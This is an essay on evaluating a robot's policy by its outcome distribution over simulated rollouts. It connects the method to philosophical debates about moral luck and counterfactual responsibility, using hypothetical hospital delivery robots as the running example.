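# Judging a Robot's Policy by Re-running It in Simulation Instead of by Its One Actual Outcome

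## What it means to judge a robot by re-running its policy

A robot's policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. Because a policy is software, an evaluator can re-run it many times in simulation after an accident and judge the robot by the spread of outcomes instead of the one that occurred. This approach bears on the older philosophical problem of moral luck. People blame a careless driver who kills a child far more than an equally careless driver who meets nobody on the road, although only chance separates the two.

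Suppose a hospital runs two delivery robots, and both pass a blind corner where people step out of a side corridor. The robot on policy A slows down before the corner and injures someone in 0.1% of its passages. The robot on policy B keeps its speed and injures someone in 2%. On the one day that anyone watches, A's robot hits a visitor and B's robot rolls past an empty side corridor. A judge who knows only those two outcomes will rank A below B, even though B is twenty times as dangerous.

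How often would that happen? If the two passages are independent of each other, the probabilities multiply:

| What happens when each robot passes once | Probability | Ranking by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither robot hits anyone | 97.902% | None |
| Only B's robot hits someone | 1.998% | Right |
| Only A's robot hits someone | 0.098% | Wrong |
| Both hit someone | 0.002% | None |

In about 97.9% of pairs, nobody gets hurt and the judge learns almost nothing, since a clean passage is only 1.02 times as likely under A as under B. The judge learns more when exactly one robot hits someone, which happens in about 2.1% of pairs, though the ranking is wrong in about 4.7% of those (0.098 divided by 2.096). The unlucky day in the example, when only A's robot hits someone, is rare, at roughly one pair in a thousand. It still matters because inquiries start from injuries, so A's robot is investigated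 when it hits someone, while B's riskier policy escapes scrutiny after the 98% of its passages that end without injury.

### Policies, episodes and rollouts

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes a policy as π(a | s), the probability that an agent takes action a when it is in state s. At each time step the agent draws its action from these probabilities. A policy may put all the probability on one action, but many trained policies spread it over several, so the same robot may brake a little earlier on one pass than on the next.

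An episode is one run of a policy from a starting situation to an end. For the delivery robot, an episode might run from entering the corridor to clearing the corner. The realized episode is the one that happened in the world. A rollout is one simulated episode. Santana uses "rollout" more broadly, for any sequence of states and actions that an agent goes through in an episode, simulated or not.

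Chance affects an episode through the starting situation, the robot's random choice of action, and how the surroundings respond. The robot also sees only part of its surroundings. Santana gives the example of an agent that moves through a three-dimensional space and perceives only what is in its field of view. At a blind corner, neither robot can tell whether a visitor is around it, but B's robot passes at full speed while A's slows down.

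If an evaluator runs either policy past the corner a thousand times, the results will vary from run to run. A policy's outcome distribution is the set of outcomes it produces over many rollouts, with the frequency of each. For B, nobody is hurt in 98% of rollouts and somebody is hurt in 2%, though a real evaluator would want to distinguish between near misses, bruises and broken hips. These percentages depend on the situation distribution, which is the set of situations from which the evaluator draws the rollouts, with the probability of each. If the situations came from a night shift with empty corridors, both policies' harm rates would fall.

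Robotics already treats averaging as the ordinary way to find out what a policy is worth. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues estimate the value of a state under a policy by averaging the reward the agent collects after each visit to it:

V(x) = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

N is the number of visits, and each G is the total reward that followed one visit. If the reward is −1 for an injury and 0 for everything else, and later rewards are not discounted, the value of approaching the corner is −0.001 under A and −0.02 under B. A judge who looks only at the realized episode uses the same formula with N = 1. That estimate is 0 on nearly every day and −1 on the others, whichever policy the robot runs.

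### The Control Principle and three kinds of luck

The moral case against judging by one outcome rests on the Control Principle, the claim that agents are morally assessable only for what depends on factors under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) draws the corollary that two people deserve the same moral assessment if nothing separates them except things that neither could control. Most people find this obvious but violate it in particular cases. Bernard Williams named this phenomenon "moral luck" in a 1976 paper and expected the term to sound like an oxymoron. Thomas Nagel's reply, also titled *Moral Luck*, distinguished several kinds.

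Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out. Nagel's example is a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and dies, he will blame himself for the death; if no child appears, he has only a small negligence to regret, though he was equally negligent in both cases. Nagel also points out that in criminal law, a bird flying into the path of a bullet can reduce a murder to an attempt, which carries a lighter penalty. In the robot version, two identical machines run policy B and both go past the corner, where a visitor steps out in front of one of them. Because both machines run a copy of the same file, we don't have to assume they were equally careless, as we do with two human drivers.

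Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations an agent meets. Nagel's example is a concentration camp officer who, without the Nazis' rise to power, could have lived peacefully and hurt nobody. Policy B might never injure anyone in a hospital without blind corners, even though it would have the same tendency to keep up speed.

Constitutive luck concerns the traits and dispositions an agent has. People condemn the envious, even an envious man who congratulates his rivals warmly and does nothing to spoil their success, though he has little say in whether he feels envy. Policy B may keep its speed because its developers rewarded punctual deliveries during training, and the robot had no say in that. (Nagel's list has a fourth entry, luck in how earlier causes determine an agent. He treats it as the problem of free will, and some philosophers think the circumstantial and constitutive kinds already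 cover it.)

Averaging over many simulated runs around the same corner removes resultant luck from the assessment. It removes circumstantial luck only to the extent that the evaluator also varies the situations. It does not remove constitutive luck, because every rollout uses the same policy.

Nagel comes close to this proposal. He writes that when people decide under uncertainty, it seems rational to set aside what happened afterward and assess the decision in light of the probabilities. He did not believe this solves the problem of moral luck. It is also hard to do in practice, because nobody knows the probabilities for most human decisions, but an evaluator can estimate them for a robot's policy by re-running it in simulation.

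### The procedure

The proposal comes to six steps.

1. Record the episode. The log has to hold what the robot's sensors registered, what the robot did and when, and which version of the policy it ran. If the policy carries a memory of recent observations, the log needs that as well.
2. Rebuild the episode in a simulator: the corridor, the robot's load and speed, the visitor's path.
3. Choose what to redraw. The evaluator might keep the corridor and the load and redraw the moment at which the visitor steps out. Each run is then a counterfactual rollout, one that starts from the realized episode, keeps some of its facts and redraws others. Which facts belong on which side is probably the most contestable decision in the whole procedure.
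4. Run the policy many times. In each rollout the simulator produces an observation, the policy returns an action, and the simulator moves the scene forward by a step, over and over until the episode ends.
5. Score the outcomes, as injury or no injury, or by severity.
6. Judge, by comparing the outcome distribution with a standard. That could be another policy, a harm rate the hospital accepted in advance, or a careful person pushing a trolley round the same corner.

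If the simulator is accurate, ten thousand rollouts of each policy would produce about 10 injuries under A and about 200 under B, which would reverse the verdict of the single day. The hospital would still need the standard in step 6 to decide whether A, at one injury in a thousand passages, is good enough to keep.

Engineers already carry out most of these steps to compare policies rather than to assign blame. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) includes the rebuilding step, but adjusts the real scene to match the simulation. The researchers chose starting positions in simulation and overlaid the simulated image on a live camera stream, and an operator moved the real objects until the two matched. An accident investigator cannot change the original scene and has to fit the simulation to the record, which is harder wherever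 the record has gaps.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) carries out steps 3 to 5 on a small scale. One simulated run and one real run from the same starting position can agree poorly, so for each real trial the researchers drew 20 starting positions from a two-centimetre square around the real one, ran the policy from each in simulation, and averaged the results. A judge who replayed the hospital accident only once, from the best reconstruction, would face the same risk of poor agreement.

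Running a policy thousands of times in simulation has become faster. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboScope Kit*, timed an evaluation of 5,000 simulated episodes of two-armed manipulation tasks on four graphics processors. It took 17.5 hours with existing software and 66 minutes with theirs, or about 0.8 seconds an episode. Nobody walks through the scene in those episodes. A corridor with people who notice the robot and step aside is harder to model, so the figure is a guide to computing time but doesn't show how much work a good reconstruction takes.

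### Copying, resetting and running again

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) observe in *'Put the Car on the Stand'* that nobody can replay a human defendant's actual thought process at a trial, so courts must instead reconstruct it after the fact by asking whether the person acted in a way consistent with, say, purposeful harm. Sending the driver down the same street again would not help, because a driver who remembers killing a child is no longer in the state of mind being judged.

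An evaluator can copy a robot's policy, clear its memory of the last episode and start it again from the same point. Wu and colleagues routinely run several copies of one policy side by side. When they compared their accelerated system with the original evaluation of the two-armed tasks, every episode ended with the same outcome at the same time step. Such exactness is useful because an investigator can replay the actual episode unchanged, before redrawing anything, and check that the simulated robot does what the real one did. If it does not, the investigator has little reason to trust the rollouts that follow.

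Repeating the episode with the physical robot is a poor substitute for simulation, even if it puts no visitors at risk. Physical resets and surroundings vary from trial to trial, which *Atomic-WAM* (2026) gives as a reason real-world evaluation is hard to reproduce. In simulation the evaluator controls both. But the evaluator can copy only the policy. The simulated visitor is a model, and any error in it affects the outcome distribution.

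Judson and colleagues translate the policy's program into logic, rather than sampling its behaviour, and use a solver to work out what it might do, or necessarily would do, across a family of situations. In their main example, a self-driving car without the right of way enters an intersection because it perceives that another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight and they collide. The car's behaviour fits a reasonable driver, an impatient one, or a malicious one looking for chances to cause a crash. Two counterfactual questions distinguish the three. The first is whether a different turn signal could have kept the car stationary. The second is whether the car would have waited, perhaps to bait the other car into a collision, if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn. The answers are yes and no for the reasonable car, no and no for the impatient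 one, and no and yes for the malicious one.

The method can establish whether the robot could injure someone at this corner, but the hospital needs to know how often that would happen. An injury is possible under both policy A and policy B, so the evaluator can distinguish them only by how frequently injuries occur. Estimating those frequencies requires rollouts.

### Who the verdict falls on

Whether a robot can be blamed at all is disputed. *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (2017) applies the distinction between what is and is not in an agent's control to AI systems, including on the question of moral luck. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) cites the opposing argument that artificial agents cannot behave ethically because they would need to be conscious. It also reports a worry that people will shift blame onto machines to escape it themselves. *Hiding Behind Machines*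 (2021) raises the opposite worry, that human operators may end up filling gaps in responsibility for systems they do not really control.

The procedure does not require deciding whether a machine can be responsible. Judson and colleagues call that question deeply contentious and avoid it. In their approach, an investigator establishes how the program decides, and that finding supports a judgment of its controller, the party that released it. The hospital may respond to a verdict against policy B only by withdrawing it. Judging the people behind B goes further, and the Control Principle excuses them less than it would excuse the robot. The disposition not to slow down at a blind corner is constitutive luck for the robot, but the developers chose the training that produced it, and they could have run the ten thousand rollouts before the first delivery.

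## Philosophical arguments for judging what an agent would have done

Judging a robot by its harm rate over ten thousand rollouts means judging it by things it never did. Philosophers have defended judging people this way since at least the 1980s, as a way out of the problem of moral luck. Their positions range from the cautious view that an outcome is evidence about the person behind it to the bold view that people are responsible for wrongs they never had a chance to commit. They wrote about human beings, so every application to the hospital robots below is an inference from their arguments, not something they claimed.

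### Outcomes as evidence

Norvin Richards argued in 1986 that we judge people for what they would have done, and that what they did is often our strongest evidence of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this "epistemic argument" with the example of two would-be murderers, one of whom fails. Observers rarely know how firmly either man was committed. Success suggests a serious commitment to a finished plan, but observers can't tell from a failure whether the man had that commitment. If they knew that both men had the same intentions and resolve, they would have no reason to treat them differently.

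Richards also argues that luck in an agent's circumstances affects what a judge knows, but not what the agent deserves. On this view, a Nazi sympathiser and a man with identical dispositions who moved to Argentina in 1929 deserve the same judgment, though only the first has supplied the evidence for it.

The hospital example shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know whether a robot runs policy A or policy B and thinks the two equally likely. One injury raises the probability of B from 50% to about 95% (0.02 divided by 0.021), while one passage without an injury lowers it only to 49.5%. An evaluator who knows only that the robot injured someone is therefore right to suspect that it runs B, even if it turns out to run A. Ten thousand rollouts from an accurate simulator would outweigh that one injury, though the injury would still be a good reason to check the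 simulator.

Without a simulator, it is better to judge robots by results. A hospital that withdraws whichever robot injures someone first will withdraw B's about 95% of the time. The hospital needs no access to the software, and no manufacturer can get around the rule by describing how careful its robot was meant to be. But the hospital can't apply the rule until someone is injured, which happens on average after about 48 passages by each robot.

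In 1984, Henning Jensen gave a different practical reason for blaming people less when the risks they take happen to cause no harm. He argued that everyone takes some risks, and that blaming people for each one would demand a standard of care nobody could meet. This reason matters much less for robots, because a hospital can examine every risk a policy takes without holding any person to that standard.

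David Enoch (2019) compares moral judgment to judging a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge her choice by the probabilities she had, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch adds that how well someone acted in the circumstances they faced predicts their future conduct better than the result does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often predict from past results anyway, rationally or not. For a hospital deciding whether to keep policy B, Enoch's point about prediction is probably the most important reason, because it doesn't depend on whether the robot deserves praise or blame.

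### Responsible for more things, or more responsible

Michael Zimmerman extended the argument in 2002 by distinguishing the scope of responsibility, meaning the things someone is responsible for, from its degree, meaning how responsible they are. In his example, two assassins, George and Georg, have the same plan. George shoots his target dead. Georg would have done the same, but a truck blocks his line of sight. The scope of George's responsibility includes a death because of luck, but Zimmerman says both men are responsible to the same degree.

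In the purest cases of circumstantial luck, where the agent has not even formed a plan, Zimmerman holds that there is nothing Georg is responsible for, so the scope of his responsibility is zero, but that he is still responsible because he would freely have done the wrong had his circumstances been different. Zimmerman applies this to character too. If Georg held back only because he was timid, or was too deaf to hear the insults that would have provoked him, he is as responsible as George. Zimmerman makes an exception only for traits so essential that Georg would not be Georg without them.

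The distinction suits robots well. An incident log records scope, and an outcome distribution measures something close to degree. When A's robot hits the visitor, A has an injury in its scope and B has none, although B is worse in degree. The hospital owes compensation for the injury that happened, and it should use the harm rate to decide which policy to withdraw.

Some philosophers reply that two people cannot differ in the scope of their blame without also differing in its degree. If both are to blame for the same thing and one is also to blame for something else, she must be more to blame, just as an object gets heavier when you add any weight to it. Peels, in *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, answers that blameworthiness may be more like interest, since someone interested in two subjects need not be more interested than someone interested in one. A robot has both kinds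 of quantity. B's injury count goes up with each accident, as weight does, but its harm rate is 2% however many people it has already hit.

Matt Talbert (2024) defends the separation with an argument about causation. Two assassins shoot the same victim. In one version either bullet alone would have killed him, and in the other it took both. Theories of causation differ on which version makes each assassin more of a cause. Talbert argues that we may need such a theory to say what the assassins are responsible for, but that it would be odd to revise our view of how blameworthy they are because we had changed our minds about causation. Likewise, an investigator at the hospital might have to settle how far the visitor's own inattention caused the collision before attributing the injury to the robot, but could measure B's harm rate without settling this.

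Zimmerman admits that his view "opens up the floodgates". Hartman argues in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility* that, on this view, everyone is infinitely blameworthy, because there are infinitely many situations in which they would have acted badly. What a person actually does would then make only a trivial difference to their record, so they would have little moral reason to behave well.

Averaging avoids this problem because the evaluator divides the number of simulated injuries by the number of rollouts. Two hundred simulated injuries therefore don't count as two hundred offences, and running more rollouts makes the estimate more precise without counting further against the policy. But averaging requires a probability for each situation, and Zimmerman's account has none because every situation in which Georg would have killed counts in full.

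### Nearby possible worlds

Peels tries to keep Zimmerman's distinction while shutting the floodgates. He begins with three claims that all look plausible and seem unable to be true together:

1. Nobody is blameworthy for what is beyond their control.
2. Events that are due to luck are beyond one's control.
3. People sometimes properly blame each other for events that are due to luck.

In Peels's example, he and his friend Tom shoot at targets in his garden, knowing that two girls are playing in the bushes. The girls jump out to scare them. One crosses the path of Peels's bullet and dies, while Tom hits only his target. Both men took the same risk, so Peels holds that they are equally blameworthy, though only Peels is to blame for a death. The first claim is then true of the degree of blame but not of its scope, meaning what a person is to blame for, and the conflict disappears.

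The claim that luck cannot affect a person's degree of blameworthiness runs into trouble with people who were not in the garden. Another friend, Fred, would have shot just as recklessly, but his car broke down on the way. Bert would have too, if he and Peels had ever met and become friends. If the claim is right, Fred and Bert seem as blameworthy as the shooters. Such cases can be extended with no obvious limit. Peels might have been a fifteenth-century Aztec priest, and if he would then have freely sacrificed a peasant, he seems as blameworthy now as a priest who actually did.

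Peels's answer is that it is no matter of luck that he isn't an Aztec priest. He defines an event as lucky or unlucky for a person at a time if it meets three conditions:

- The person lacks control over it.
- It is significant to the person.
- It happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of nearby possible worlds, where conditions at that time are the same or nearly the same.

The rotation of Jupiter's upper atmosphere is beyond everyone's control, but it isn't luck because it matters to nobody. Finding your car where you left it isn't luck either, because the car is still there in nearby possible worlds, even though most possible worlds have no cars. If ten thieves had set out to steal it and each had failed by accident, you would be lucky to find it there.

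Peels tests the definition on three men. Heinrich betrays a Jew during the Second World War. His brother Karl would do so too, but happens not to know of a hiding place. Alex lives in Australia sixty years later and would have betrayed someone if he had lived in the wartime Netherlands with a different character. Peels judges Karl as blameworthy as Heinrich, because Karl could so easily have known of a hiding place. Alex's betrayal does not count, because it happens only in a distant possible world. Unlike Zimmerman, Peels insists that Karl must be to blame *for* something, namely his readiness to betray anyone whose hiding place he discovered.

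A rollout that shifts the visitor's step into the corridor by half a second is a nearby world in roughly this sense, while one in which policy B drives a forklift in a foundry is distant. The evaluator has to decide how distant a world to include, and Peels, who considers the vagueness of "nearby" an advantage, gives little help with that. His definition also can't be used to rank the two policies. A's robot injures no one in 99.9% of passages and B's injures no one in 98%, so an injury by either counts as bad luck, and only the frequencies distinguish the policies.

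Peels imagines Jenny, who lives in a peaceful democracy but would have committed racist cruelties if she had grown up in Nazi Germany. She is not to blame for this, because a German childhood would have given her a different character, and she has no control over that. But if a time machine could take her to Nazi Germany with her present character, she could do something now about how she would act there. Peels accepts that she might then be as blameworthy as someone who had committed the cruelties. This concession has larger consequences for robots than for people, because anyone with a policy's file can install it unchanged in another hospital. The robot's developers, though not the robot itself, have control over how it would behave there.

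### Two attacks on nearness

Hartman argues that considering only nearby possible worlds does not exclude radically different conduct. In Hartman's example, Ben is an average man whose parents did not board a certain plane. In most nearby worlds they boarded, the plane exploded because of the maintenance crew's errors, and Ben took revenge by killing several of the airline's employees. Hartman argues that, on Peels's view, the actual Ben is as blameworthy as a murderer because he would freely have killed in those worlds.

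Kosterec (2024), in *On the Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, replies that the example misuses the definition, since an unlucky event has to occur in the actual world and the parents' boarding occurs everywhere else. Kosterec seems to pick the wrong event, because Ben's parents did stay off the plane in the actual world, and Hartman had already identified this as the luck in question. Kosterec grants that a modified version, in which the parents board in the actual world and in only some of the nearby ones, is a problem for Peels.

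Ben's case depends on time, because a small difference at the airport had months or years to turn him into someone else. A rollout of the blind corner lasts a few seconds, and the policy is the same file at the end as at the start, so the evaluator doesn't have this problem. It could return for a robot that keeps learning in service, because a single odd delivery might change its later behaviour.

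Kosterec then offers his own counterexample. Robert and Rik both shoot at someone, intending to kill. Robert succeeds, but Rik's bullet hits a bird. In every nearby world, both men shoot and neither kills anybody. Robert's killing is therefore extremely unlucky by Peels's definition, and the two men should be equally blameworthy. But it is unclear what Rik would be to blame for, since he kills nobody in any world that counts and Peels requires blame to be for something.

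The obvious answer is that Rik is to blame for trying to kill someone. Kosterec objects that Zimmerman, in a similar case, would leave the scope empty, and that a killing must occur in at least one relevant world to enter Rik's scope. Neither point looks decisive, because Peels already disagrees with Zimmerman about empty scopes, and the attempt did occur in the actual world.

The example is a more serious problem for an evaluator who counts only injuries. If a policy steered at people who always happened to be behind a glass wall, its rollouts would show no injuries, and it would look as safe as a careful robot's policy. The evaluator has to score the robot's actions as well as their outcomes to detect such a policy. Robert's half of the story is also useful for interpreting a real accident that matches none of ten thousand rollouts. Extreme bad luck could explain the mismatch, but a mistake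 in the simulator or in the choice of situations is usually a better explanation.

### Jimmy's detour and Jenny's utopia

Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, rejects this whole strategy, which he calls the "counterfactual gambit". He thinks its defenders are committed to the principle that someone who would freely do something in certain circumstances is as responsible as if she had been in those circumstances and freely done it.

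Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he doesn't drive past. The principle makes him as culpable as someone who broke the promise, which seems plainly wrong. Defenders might restrict the principle to circumstances the agent cannot control. But then if the McDonald's closes down, Jimmy can no longer choose whether to drive past it while it is open, so he becomes culpable, which would be a case of moral luck.

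Peels replies that Jimmy also differs from a promise-breaker in that he would freely avoid the temptation. An evaluator can take the same kind of difference between policies into account. Imagine a third policy that handles the blind corner badly but plans its routes to avoid it. If every rollout begins two metres from the corner, this policy fails, even though it would rarely be there in service. Rollouts that begin at the loading bay include the detour, so the policy gets credit for avoiding the corner.

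Hanna's version of Jenny lives in an isolated utopia and has never developed the traits that help people resist tyranny. She would collaborate under conditions like those in Nazi Germany. Hanna denies that she is as culpable as an actual collaborator, because those conditions are too far removed from her life to give her strong reasons to worry about them. Peels agrees about Jenny, for nearly the same reason. The case of the assassin Georg, whose circumstances differed from George's only by a truck, remains in dispute. Hanna holds that even Georg is less culpable because he murdered nobody, but admits some unease about a man who was stopped partway through his plan only by luck.

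Hanna argues that the Control Principle does not imply its corollary, which forbids judging two people differently when only luck separates them. George is judged for a murder and Georg for a plan to murder. Each had control over what he is judged for, so the principle is satisfied even though the judgments differ. If Hanna is right, the Control Principle alone does not oblige a hospital to judge two copies of policy B alike when one has hit somebody. The hospital still has Enoch's reason to judge them alike, which is that both copies will behave the same way tomorrow.

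The gambit is harder to apply to praise than to blame. Hanna imagines Jimmy, a racist who would help a suffering person of another race out of spontaneous sympathy, and who avoids such people so that he won't. Hanna finds nothing praiseworthy in him. Peels, who limits his own theory to blame, thinks Jimmy might deserve a little credit, but that his reasons for staying away outweigh it. Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, might deserve no less praise if he would have done so in only a few nearby situations, because he really did save people. But whether to admire a rescue seems to be a separate question from whether to count on the next one. A hospital should not rely on a robot that stopped for a child once but would have stopped in only one rollout out of five.

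### Is there a fact about what an agent would do?

All these arguments assume that claims about what someone would freely have done can be true. Many philosophers doubt this, especially libertarians about free will, who hold that a free choice is not causally determined.

Hartman gives two reasons to doubt that there are facts about what someone would freely have done. First, such a claim seems to need something in the world that makes it true, and nothing suitable exists for an undetermined choice that nobody made. Second, on David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, "If Alice were in this situation, she would freely lie" is true only if she lies in all the closest worlds where she is in it. If her choice is really open, she lies in some of those worlds and tells the truth in others that are identical up to the moment of choice, so this claim and all others like it are false. Someone who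 insists that luck cannot affect responsibility then has no facts to replace the lucky ones, and can hold people responsible for only a tiny fraction of what they do.

Zimmerman's fallback is that if there was a 99% probability that Georg would freely have killed, then either he is 99% as responsible as George or there is a 99% chance that he is equally responsible. Hanna points out that "it is probably true that Georg would have killed" only repeats the disputed claim with less confidence. The alternative wording, "Georg would probably have killed", avoids this problem but leads to strange verdicts. In Hartman's example, Owen plans to kill a rival and has a 99% probability of doing it when he gets the chance, but when the chance comes, he freely decides not to. On this view, he would still be 99% as blameworthy as an attempted murderer.

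This objection is much weaker against a robot. If the evaluator fixes the policy file, the sensor readings and the random numbers that the software draws, the robot's action is determined, and anyone who doubts a claim about it can check by running the file. If the random numbers vary, the policy still gives the probability of each action, so the stored policy is what makes "the robot would probably keep its speed" true. Hartman accepts that determined actions do not face the difficulty about truth. He replies that a determined agent is subject to luck in the causes that determine it, and that it would be odd to accept this luck while excluding every other kind. His reply is compatible with the proposal, because rollouts of a fixed policy are not meant to remove constitutive luck.

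Two points from the dispute still apply. The first is that whether B's robot injures anyone depends on what a person in the side corridor would freely do, which running the robot's software does not establish. The simulator supplies a probabilistic model of the visitor, and a philosopher who thinks there is no fact about what this visitor would have done can accept that model only as a summary of how visitors tend to behave. The second is the warning, from Owen's case, against reading a probability as a share of guilt. B's 2% is a forecast of injuries, and it still holds after the robot passes without injuring anyone, because nothing in that passage corresponds to Owen's change of heart.

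### Blame for what never happened

Judith Jarvis Thomson described two judges who would both take a bribe if offered one. Only one gets an offer, and he takes it. Zimmerman and Peels would call them equally blameworthy, and many who agree feel that any other verdict would be unfair to the judge who had the bad luck to be tempted. Hartman, following Hanna, replies that it isn't unfair to hold people responsible only for what actually happened, because the same standard applies to both judges and only one has broken it.

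Hartman supports this with an argument about what blame is for. He imagines Charles, who enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. In a nearby possible world, Charles loses his job, goes to a casino in despair and gambles away his family's savings. His wife, Jan, knows he would do this and resents him for it now. On one influential account, blame protests something in the wrongdoer's attitude and invites him to see it and feel remorse. But Charles finds the idea of gambling away the savings repugnant and has no intention of doing it. Jan therefore has nothing in his attitude to protest, and Hartman concludes that Charles is not blameworthy at all.

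Kosterec again objects that Peels's theory doesn't cover the unlucky event, because it never happens in the actual world. This objection may protect Peels, but it doesn't help Zimmerman. Peels could add that Charles isn't lucky to have his job, because he keeps it in most nearby worlds.

Being able to run the policy does not weaken this objection, because a rollout shows what the robot would do, and the objection is that nobody is to blame for what they *would* do. If anything, it applies more strongly to a robot, which cannot understand a protest. But the hospital can withdraw every copy of policy B without answering the objection, including copies that have never touched anyone, because they are dangerous. Similarly, a court administrator who learned about both judges would have good reason to remove both from the bench, but grounds to prosecute only one for taking a bribe. The objection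 also does not protect the developers, who actually released B and can understand a complaint about it.

### Which kinds of luck to exclude

Many philosophers hold that moral judgment should not depend on luck in results but may depend on luck in circumstances or character. Hartman argues in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality* that fairness cannot justify this distinction. He imagines five women who differ only by luck, and each has a counterpart among the delivery robots.

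| Driver | What happens to her | Counterpart among the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Killer | Drives home drunk, hits the kerb and kills a pedestrian | Runs policy B and hits a visitor |
| Merely Reckless | Hits the same kerb, with nobody on it | Runs B past an empty side corridor |
| No Start | Gets into her car drunk, but it won't start | Runs B and breaks down before the corner |
| Works Tonight | Has to work and misses the party | Runs B on a ward with no blind corners |
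| Scarred Childhood | Lost her father to a drunk driver and never drives drunk | Runs a policy whose training penalised speed at corners |

Hartman argues that if it is unfair to blame Killer more than Merely Reckless because Merely Reckless's kerb was empty, it is also unfair to blame Merely Reckless more than Works Tonight because Works Tonight had a shift. Applied consistently, this standard of fairness would make people responsible only if they had created themselves, so nobody would be responsible for anything. Hartman prefers to accept that morality is unfair.

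Eduardo Rivera-López proposes accepting luck only where the practice of holding people responsible could not survive without it. He argues that we can do without luck in results, but not luck in circumstances. Philip Swenson (2022) tries to make luck in circumstances fair by averaging the praise and blame an agent could earn, weighted by probability. In his example, Alice comes across a drowning child and has a 90% chance of completing a rescue. Success would earn her 10 units of praise, and failure 90 units of blame. Her expected desert is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as that of Claire, who meets nobody on her walk. Swenson sets the units so that every agent's average comes out equal. An evaluator does similar arithmetic for the opposite purpose, to find out which policy is worse.

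The first four robots in the table get the same verdict from rollouts, as long as the simulated situations include blind corners. The fifth gets its own verdict because it runs a different file. Judging by rollouts therefore leaves out a robot's circumstances but not its constitution, which here means its training. Most philosophers draw the line elsewhere. The reason for drawing it here is to predict harm, not to be fair to the robots. The hospital can move a robot to another ward in an afternoon, so its current ward is a poor guide to the harm it will do, whereas its training goes with it to every ward.

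The verdict on policies A and B also does not depend on denying moral luck. Michael Otsuka holds that bad results can make someone more blameworthy, but only if they could have avoided blame altogether. On this view, a driver who takes every precaution and hits a dog is not to blame, while a reckless driver who hits one is more to blame than a reckless driver who gets home without incident. If slowing down is all the care that the blind corner requires, A's robot is like the careful driver when it hits the visitor, and B's robot is like the reckless driver who got home. Otsuka would therefore still have to rank B below A.

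## What to hold fixed and what to redraw in a re-run

After A's robot hits the visitor, ten thousand accurate rollouts could put A's harm rate at 100%, 2% or 0.1%, depending on what the evaluator holds fixed. The rate is 100% if the evaluator keeps every fact of the accident, 2% if they keep only the visitor's presence behind the corner, and 0.1% if they redraw that too. Each figure is correct for a different question, but only the last is the harm rate used so far to distinguish A from B.

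### The outcome as a function

The outcome of an episode depends on four things:

Y = f(π, s, w, n)

Here π is the policy, s is the starting situation, w is chance in the world and n is chance inside the policy. At the blind corner, s includes whether anyone is standing out of sight in the side corridor, while w includes when that person steps out and how well the wheels grip the floor. If the policy picks randomly among actions, n is the random numbers it draws. The function f is deterministic, so the four inputs together determine whether the robot hits somebody.

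A structural causal model computes each quantity from its causes and independent random inputs. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) shows that any task in which an agent acts step by step on partial information can be modeled this way. In the paper's example, Alice had two job offers and took the one with the higher salary despite an awkward interview. A month later, she knows her employer well and has heard about the other company from a friend, so she can hold the facts about both companies fixed and ask how she would have fared at the other one. A probability alone, such as "B hits 40% of the people behind the corner", describes many passages and can't be used to work out what B would have done to this visitor.

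Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give the names that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses for the three steps of a counterfactual:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden chance factors from the record.
2. Action: change something, such as the policy.
3. Prediction: run the model forward with the inferred factors in place.

For the hospital, suppose a person stands behind the corner in 5% of passages. When someone is there, A hits them 2% of the time and B hits them 40% of the time, so their overall rates are 0.1% and 2%. If the log shows an injury, somebody was certainly there. If it shows only that B's robot passed without hitting anyone, the probability that somebody was there drops from 5% to about 3.1% (0.05 × 0.60 divided by 0.98). The evaluator can then replace policy B with A and run the passage again.

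### Keeping everything reproduces the accident

If the evaluator changes nothing and keeps every chance factor, the same function receives the same inputs and returns the same outcome, as Oberst and Sontag prove for their models. The inference step keeps only the combinations of chance factors under which the original policy would have produced the recorded episode, so ten thousand such rollouts of A's accident would produce ten thousand injuries. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a small example in which a step that normally happens 40% of the time becomes certain once the evaluator conditions on having seen it.

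Re-running an accident therefore removes no luck unless the evaluator redraws something. A perfect reconstruction, however expensive, is the realized episode over again.

Buesing and colleagues prove that if the model is right and the recorded episodes are a fair sample, an evaluator can keep any subset of the chance factors, redraw the others, and still get the same average result as from fresh rollouts. For example, suppose A makes 100,000 ordinary passages and someone is behind the corner in 5,000 of them. Re-running those 5,000 with the person kept in place gives about 100 injuries. The other 95,000 give none, so the average injury rate is 0.1%, the same as for fresh rollouts.

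Accident investigations start from a biased sample because they examine only passages that ended in injury. Somebody was behind the corner in every accident on file, so rollouts that keep the person there give a harm rate of 2%, twenty times A's real rate. The 2% is a sound estimate of how often A harms someone who is behind the corner, but it is misleading as a forecast of injuries per passage.

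### When the record improves on a fresh start

A fresh rollout uses nothing from the actual episode and draws everything, including the starting situation, from a model. This seems the natural choice for predicting harm, but the prediction can't be better than the model of the situations.

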